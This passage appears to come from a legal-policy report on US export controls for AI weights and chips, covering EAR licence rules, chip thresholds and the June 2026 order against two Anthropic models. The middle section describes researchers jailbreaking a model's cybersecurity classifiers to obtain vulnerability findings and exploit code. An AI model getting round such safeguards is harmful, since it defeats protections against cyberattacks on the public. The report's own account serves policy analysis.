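The first concerns destinations under a comprehensive embargo, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, where even EAR99 items usually need a licence. China is under a US arms embargo but not a general trade embargo, so an American laboratory could in principle send closed weights to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai without a licence. The rule that stops a Chinese company's Dublin subsidiary from freely buying advanced chips does not cover weights either. This is a strange result for controls that BIS built to limit China's AI, and it may not last once someone tries to use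 it.

BIS can also restrict named recipients through its Entity List of foreign companies and other parties. Sending them items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, generally requires a licence. A listed company cannot avoid this requirement by having an office in a friendly country. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) says that BIS may list a foreign party that acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if it has broken no export rule. BIS gave the example of training models for Chinese companies when those models could support weapons or military intelligence.

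BIS could use that power to list a company that an American group had set up in Switzerland, if it found that the company was acting against US interests. Suppliers would then need a licence to send the company US chips or software. This would make it much harder for the company to replace worn-out hardware and train its next model, but it would not retrieve weights the company already had.

The last set of limits depends on how the recipient will use the weights. An exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows that the item will go into certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, or to a military-intelligence user in a country of concern such as China or Russia. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such a use or user, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by ignoring the evidence. A separate rule covers ordinary military use. For China, it has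 long covered only specified items from the control list, which would leave out EAR99 weights, but it is much broader for Russia.

An is-informed letter can impose a licence requirement regardless of what the exporter knows. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that § 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send such a letter if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. The provision covers any item subject to the EAR, including closed weights. The Commerce Department cited it in the June 2026 order but extended the requirement to foreign persons everywhere, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented.

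### When know-how is controlled technology

Passing on specific, unpublished information can be an export, but an engineer's general skill is not. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) defines technology as information, in any form, that is "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR use the word "required" instead. Control list entries that use that word cover only the information peculiarly responsible for an item reaching the controlled level of performance. Information about a chip's cooling fan could be useful for building the chip without being "required" in this sense.

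Whether an engineer needs a licence to share such information therefore depends on what it helps someone make. Two engineers might leave an American laboratory for a Singaporean-owned company. One brings the unpublished design of an advanced AI chip. Since November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement for such chips going to Singapore has also covered the related technology, so she needs a licence to share the design. The other explains how the laboratory chose its training data and kept a three-month training run from failing. This helps the company make a language model, which no longer has an entry on the list, so he ordinarily needs no licence, even though his information may be worth more to the company than hers.

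The same reasoning applies to foreign staff inside the United States. Showing an Indian researcher the laboratory's training code is still a deemed export to India, but deemed exports of EAR99 technology to India ordinarily need no licence.

The definition is hard to apply to general-purpose models because the same weights can help with thousands of tasks. A model might explain how to make a controlled chemical or design a controlled chip, but this does not clearly make its weights "required" for either one. A narrow model that a company trained on secret designs for a controlled product would be easier to classify as technology for that product. Mayer Brown observes that the Commerce Department did not identify, in its June 2026 order, any controlled item for which the two Anthropic models were necessary.

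### Limits on Americans working abroad

Some restrictions apply to people even when no US item is involved. Under the EAR, "US persons" include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and companies organized under US law. They need a licence to give "support" to certain foreign weapons programmes or military-intelligence users, and support can include ordinary employment. An American engineer in Oslo could break this rule using only a Norwegian laptop and her own knowledge.

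BIS explained in May 2025 how it would apply the rule to AI. If a US person knows that her work may help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, she should treat this as a warning sign and must consider who will use the model. Morrison Foerster, Akin Gump and Baker McKenzie all read the rule to mean that she needs a licence if she also knows that the model is for a weapons programme or a military-intelligence user. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes the rule more broadly, as if knowingly helping to train a model for a Chinese company could be enough to require a licence.

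The EAR's rule for US persons would not normally prevent one of the group's engineers from building a general office assistant for Norway's defence ministry. But if she helped the ministry design or operate a missile or another item on the US munitions list, she would generally need permission from the State Department, which runs separate rules on defence services. Those rules apply to work for allies too, with exemptions for some.

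None of this stops an American from moving to Norway and building a commercial model there. The limits would apply to her only if her employer took on a restricted customer or project, and she would then need to recognize that it was restricted.

### What now needs no licence

The table compares the law on ordinary transfers under the January 2025 rule, as written, with the law since its repeal. It applies to a general-purpose closed model above the old threshold of 10^26 operations, where BIS has sent no letter imposing a special requirement and the transfer involves no listed party or prohibited use.

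| Transfer | January 2025 rule, as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A US laboratory copies its weights to its own data centre in London | AIA, with security conditions | No licence |
| It gives the weights to an independent company based in Dublin | AIA, with security conditions | No licence |
| It gives the weights to an independent company based in Zurich | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence |
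| It lets a visiting academic from India study the weights in San Francisco | Unclear, because the exemption was for permanent regular employees | No licence |
| Its engineers move to Norway and explain its methods for training language models | Outside the control on weights | No licence |
| The engineers train a new closed model in Norway on chips subject to the EAR and sell a copy to a Brazilian company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence, because the weights are generally outside the EAR |

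Chips are controlled separately, so a company may be free to send weights to a country where it needs a licence to export the servers to run them. Insiders who take weights without their employer's consent could face charges for stealing trade secrets, even if the export is lawful.

BIS could restore a general control quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has decided which technical features concern it, it could list models with those features under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no permanent entry yet. Until then, a laboratory can send its weights to London or Zurich without applying for a licence, so BIS may not learn about the transfer until after it has happened.

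## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, while the Commerce Department was still not enforcing its rule on model weights, it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter to stop two of its models. Both were offline worldwide within five hours. Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

### From release to shutdown

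Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. A technique for getting around such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

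The warning that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday evening about a jailbreak its researchers had found, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

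The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that Anthropic obtain a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own engineers on temporary visas. The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable them for all customers to ensure compliance. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public by about 10 p.m.

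Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily, and Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to a small number of partners | Available to the public |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person; Anthropic disables it for everyone | Licence needed for any foreign person; Anthropic disables it for everyone |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | Still restricted and offline |
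| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; public access returns on 1 July |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that in the 26 June letter Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time. The final release also came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

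Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. In response to the order, it promised designated officials early access to any future model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help them test it. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

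### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on X that weekend. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that he said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who said the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

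According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, though he gave no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a further concern that an organization linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

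The government also had some outside support on the technical point. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute who wrote on 9 June that his team took only a few hours to build a jailbreak that got malicious answers from Fable 5. He said the team had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks.

Anthropic described Amazon's jailbreak as narrow, saying it amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even its own older and smaller Claude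 Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A source close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that the company had ever refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

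Public evidence doesn't settle whose account of the phone calls is right. The two sides disagree less on the technical question than it seems, since both accept that Amazon got past a safeguard. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the output Amazon obtained was harmless, but weaker evidence about what a more patient attacker might have got from the same model, which was presumably what worried officials.

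Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes the disagreement as a choice between two tests. The first lets a government restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, and the second lets it restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic relied on the first test. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too easily, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But an official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because none of them passed the bar Mythos had set. That reasoning applies the first test, under which the outputs in Amazon's report were weak grounds for a worldwide ban.

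Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

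Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. Courts have since disagreed about that separate measure. A California judge called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while a divided appeals court found it justified (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

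### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, covers diversion to military intelligence.

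The regulation lets BIS bind one company overnight, but it concerns particular countries and military-intelligence users. The statutory power extends beyond military intelligence but may require more procedure. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, on their reading, section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

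Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said BIS consults the other departments on licence applications but does not necessarily do so on is-informed letters. That is a fair answer about the regulation, but it does not settle the members' question about the statute.

BIS had mostly aimed its earlier letters at sales to specific Chinese customers, often before it published a broader restriction, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letter to Anthropic named no customer and applied to every foreign person.

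### Whether using a model is an export

Fable 5's users receive its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Its past opinions on cloud software also support this view. A pending bill in Congress would bring remote access under BIS's control, which suggests that current law does not.

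Commerce could reply that access gradually reveals the technology, because a foreign laboratory can distil a model by querying it at length. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule in the EAR excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. If that kind of extraction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

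Rozenshtein also suggests that the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology when they contain information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, but a translated email would not. Lutnick's order restricted the models as a whole, not any class of answers.

The objection is therefore strong for ordinary users but gives little help to a group that wants to leave the country. Copying the weights to a server in Zurich is an export under any of these readings, and foreign engineers in San Francisco who work directly with the weights probably receive a release too. A court could have struck down the ban on foreign access and still left Anthropic unable to move the weights abroad.

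### A worldwide ban from a rule about named countries

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to keep the models from Canadians and Japanese as well, and he did not explain which intelligence uses the models would serve.

The best defence of the order is that the regulation is about diversion, which usually runs through a third country. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in Canada under a false name, and Anthropic had just admitted that it could not check users' nationalities in real time. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk.

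Even if we accept that defence, the order was broader than necessary. A British researcher already working in Anthropic's San Francisco office is an unlikely channel to Russian intelligence. On 26 June Lutnick exempted such employees for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, so he could presumably have exempted them on the first day.

### Published software and free speech

The *Harvard Law Review* essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on the EAR's exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was so widely available. But Anthropic arguably published a service rather than the software, because nobody could download the weights. The exclusion would not cover Mythos 5 in any case, since only selected partners had access to it.

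For Fable 5, though, the argument creates a problem for Commerce. If answering a question releases the model's technology, Anthropic had already released it to almost anyone who wanted it, which looks much like publication. If answering a question does not release the technology, there was no export to license. Commerce could try to distinguish a paid account from publication, but it would have to explain why access is enough to trigger the control but not enough to qualify for the publication exclusion. A group secretly moving closed weights could not argue that it had published them.

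Controls on weights may also restrict speech. The leading example is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm and needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both his source code and his academic paper, according to an article in Lawfare. A federal district court held that both were protected speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens.

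People can read source code, but they can't learn anything by reading a list of a trillion weights. Legal writers disagree about how much this matters. One essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, which would give them the strongest constitutional protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is more sceptical, because a model's answers need not express what any human thinks, but it does not rule out constitutional protection in every case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

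The June order would probably have done badly by that standard. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the House members still had to ask what criteria the department would use and how long it would take.

The government could answer that it was restricting what a file can do, not an idea someone was trying to express. That answer is weaker when a developer publishes its weights for others to study. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. The answer is stronger against a company that copies closed weights to its own foreign data centre, because the company is not communicating anything to anyone.

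### The lawsuit

No court ruled on the order. The only reported challenge, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, came from a customer, an American legal software company that employs developers in Canada and was building Fable 5 into its products. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order.

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The second claim was attractive to Legion because that act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. But Lutnick had relied on ECRA, and the EAR contain no such protection.

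TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. That is true but may not matter, because section 744.22(b) does not depend on the control list. Legion would still have needed to show that access is not an export.

The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as the company's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had chosen to comply and negotiate. The next company to receive such a letter will have no judgment to rely on, and the government may again lift the order before a judge can rule.

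### Review before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order said explicitly that it did not create mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only.

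The first example of the arrangement in practice came on 26 June, when OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group. The Next Web (2026) reports that the group consisted of roughly 20 partners approved by the government. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI had received no export control letter, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models for two weeks. Kessler made this connection in July, when a congressman asked what would happen if the next laboratory did not come forward. He said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

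The administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists what developers and the public still could not find out:

- which abilities bring a model under review
- when the 30 days start, and what happens if officials have not finished by the end
- how an organization gets on the list for early access, which then had roughly 100 members
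- how a developer can contest a decision
- what the government will report publicly

In October, Conner (2026) also asked, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework prevents a developer from sharing its model with foreign governments. The answer would matter to a laboratory looking for a friendlier host country. One publicly known detail is that the framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

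The secrecy makes it easier for officials to favour one company over another, and harder for an honest company to plan.

### What such an order could do about a move abroad

If Anthropic had planned to copy Mythos 5 to a data centre of its own in London on 12 June, nothing would have stopped it that morning, because the January 2025 rule was not being enforced. After 5:21 p.m. it would have needed a licence to send the weights to London, or to let a British engineer in California work on them. Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed, because its servers and much of its staff were in the United States and it had filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $900 billion.

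Export controls would be harder to enforce against insiders who had their own copy of the weights. BIS could write to them in Switzerland, and the weights would still be subject to the EAR. But there would be no American server to shut down, and people who have already left may not care about penalties they would face only if they returned.

BIS also has to know about a plan to move a model abroad. Officials knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic had told them about the release beforehand, and they knew about the jailbreak because Amazon called. A group preparing to leave would not tell them. The voluntary framework lets officials see models that developers are about to release, but a laboratory could choose not to submit a model that it planned to keep to itself and take abroad. Lutnick's letter also named only two models, so Anthropic could have sent any of its others to London that evening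 without breaching it.

Even officials who knew about a planned move to Norway might not want to act, or might struggle to justify acting. They based the June order on a fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence, which applies less to such a move than to a public website that anyone can use under a false name. They would have to argue that the weights would be less secure in Norway, or rely on the emerging-technology power and follow whatever procedure it requires.

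The remaining problem is that a model could be sent abroad before the government acts. The government moved very fast in June, but the shutdown still came about a day after Amazon's first call. A one-terabyte model can leave the country in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

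## Which advanced chips need a licence, and for which countries and companies

A group that copied its model weights abroad would still need thousands of advanced chips there to run the model at scale and train its successor. Unlike weights, those chips are still on the Commerce Control List. Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, and where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

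### How BIS measures a chip

ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some AI servers fall under other entries because they have encryption features, so BIS added paragraphs marked ".z" to those entries to apply the same chip controls to these servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the licensing thresholds for advanced chips in October 2023, in one of three rules that, according to National Law Review, updated the 2022 controls. The thresholds use two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

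TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps the result similar whichever precision a chipmaker quotes. If a chip can use several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does in chipmakers' own figures.

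Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used to train large models, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It does about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by 16 gives nearly the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but BIS does not count that speed-up.

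Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's silicon that is made with modern transistor designs. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of this silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most tightly controlled chips. These have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips in two overlapping bands. The first is for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a performance density between 1.6 and 5.92, and the second is for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density between 3.2 and 5.92.

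| Nvidia chip | Calculation | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 624 × 8 | about 5,000 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 242 × 8 | about 1,900 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, because of its density |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | Just outside both paragraphs |

BIS uses performance density as well as TPP because a buyer could fill a data centre with small chips and reach the same total TPP as with larger ones. The L4, for example, has about an eighth of the H100's TPP, so a limit on TPP alone would not have covered it.

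Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Most gaming cards are therefore exempt, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 is not, because its TPP is about 5,300.

Chipmakers design products to fall below the thresholds. One criterion in the 2022 rule was how fast chips could exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold China the A800, which had the A100's computing speed but slower connections. BIS dropped that criterion in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In April 2025 the government nevertheless told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

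A group moving to a country where it could not get a licence might buy chips like the H20 instead. It would need nearly seven H20s, plus the buildings and electricity to run them, to match the total processing performance (TPP) of one H100. That would make training a frontier model expensive. Running one would be less of a problem, because it often depends more on memory than on peak speed, and the H20 has plenty of memory.

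A company can't easily avoid the controls by designing its own chip either. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS aimed the change at designers in places where advanced chips can't be exported without a licence. The presumption is therefore harder to overcome for an AI chip designed by a start-up in Singapore than for one designed by a start-up in Zurich.

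### The quotas of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send 3A090.a chips to any foreign country. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting buyers who accepted its security measures obtain large clusters of chips. To do this, BIS divided the world into three groups.

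The United States and the 18 listed allies formed the most favoured group. A company headquartered in one of these places could receive unlimited quantities of chips in any of them under AIA, the licence exception that also covered weights. Macau and Country Group D:5 were the least favoured, and applicants there could expect a refusal. Every other country, including Switzerland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fell between these two groups.

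Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The quota would have covered only about 13,000 of the newer GB300 processors, since Nvidia's published speeds imply a TPP of about 60,000 for each one. A government could double its country's quota by signing a security arrangement with Washington.

With a full quota of 50,000 H100s, a relocated laboratory could have reached 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlled weights, in about 58 days, assuming each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. But the laboratory would have had to share the quota with banks, universities and cloud companies in the same country, and BIS would have decided which licences to grant.

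The rule offered buyers several ways to get chips without using up a country's quota:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | Companies from the most favoured group, for sites within that group | None | No limit |
| Low Processing Performance exception | Most buyers outside Macau and D:5 | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 a year |
| National approval for a data-centre operator | Companies with headquarters outside Macau and D:5 | About 5.1 billion TPP per company in one country by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
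| Universal approval for a data-centre operator | Companies from the most favoured group | A share of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company |

The low-performance exception was for small orders, so it would have helped a university or a start-up but not a group hoping to train a frontier model. One year's allowance of 1,700 H100s would take more than four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations.

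Approved operators had to meet security standards and report to BIS. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, said BIS would closely monitor where chips were, who was using them and for what. In return, a company with universal approval did not have to apply for a licence each time it built a data centre in a new country.

The rule limited how much of its own computing power a US company could place abroad only if the company had universal approval. An approved company could keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the most favoured group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An approved company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there.

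An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia or Switzerland. It could instead have put the other 500,000 in Norway, which was in the most favoured group. That is ten times the ordinary quota for the whole of Switzerland.

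These limits would have slowed a large company that wanted to move to the Gulf or South-East Asia, but they left ways to move to a close ally. A company that did not want universal approval was not bound by the percentages and could still have used AIA to build in Norway. The requirement to keep half at home also applied only to companies with a US headquarters, so on paper an approved company could have escaped it by moving its headquarters to Ireland.

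Even so, no later chip rule has set a minimum share of computing power that American companies must keep in the United States.

### Deals in place of quotas

After BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, whether a sale needed a licence depended mainly on an older set of country groups. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters needed a licence for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of friendly countries. The older licence requirement for buyers with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country also still applied.

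D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology. Companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, which were in neither group, could buy any number of chips without a licence, unless they had a parent company in an embargoed country or planned a prohibited use. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in D:4, so they still needed licences, and governments negotiated the size of those licences.

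President Trump signed a series of AI agreements during his visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Press reports at the time described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE.

The first approvals for Gulf companies under this policy were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sales as part of "Compute Diplomacy", a wider US policy of using access to chips to build partnerships.

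If a GB300 counts as one processor, each approval came to about 2.1 billion TPP (total processing performance), or roughly 133,000 H100s. This is more than two and a half times the basic quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the whole UAE for three years. G42 might have reached a similar number under that rule by qualifying as an approved operator, but it would have had to meet published conditions.

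Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that G42 and Humain both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. Hawkins's sources, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, would not give details of the security conditions. Outsiders, including any American group looking for computing power in Abu Dhabi, therefore cannot tell whether the approvals limit who may rent the chips.

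In July 2026 BIS put part of the UAE arrangement into a public rule. It moved the UAE from D:4 to the friendly group A:5, which would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips. But BIS kept the requirement and exempted only recipients on an approved list, so the move did not by itself free AI chip exports, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* points out.

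The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, whose approval runs out on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no maximum number of chips for any of them. OpenAI could therefore equip a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi without a BIS licence, as long as the separate controls on weapons, military intelligence and other prohibited uses did not apply to the project.

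Anthropic is not on the list. It could ask BIS to add it, and the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS published the rule two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's two models. Nothing in the rule connects the two events, and Anthropic may have had no plans to build in the UAE. But a list of named companies lets officials favour one laboratory over another, which a general threshold would not.

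BIS also wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again to keep their approval if they had not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, but it did not define the phrase. Whatever that requires, foreign companies get easier access to chips by becoming American, and American companies risk losing that access if they become foreign, so the incentive is the opposite of the one people worry will make AI companies leave.

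On the day BIS published the UAE rule, its head, Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the administration was working on new rules instead.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from refusing licences for China outright to reviewing applications case by case, but only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H100 and its successor, the H200, meet that test, but the GB300 does not. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips.

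### The law since 19 November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed the unenforced worldwide licence requirement and restored the earlier one for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS singled out for their diversion risk. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, but it covers the same chips.

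Uncertainty about the rules may have let Nvidia's best chips reach Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, according to *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), a Reuters report published by NTD. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that such sales needed a licence, but it did not make legitimate data centres stop using chips they already had.

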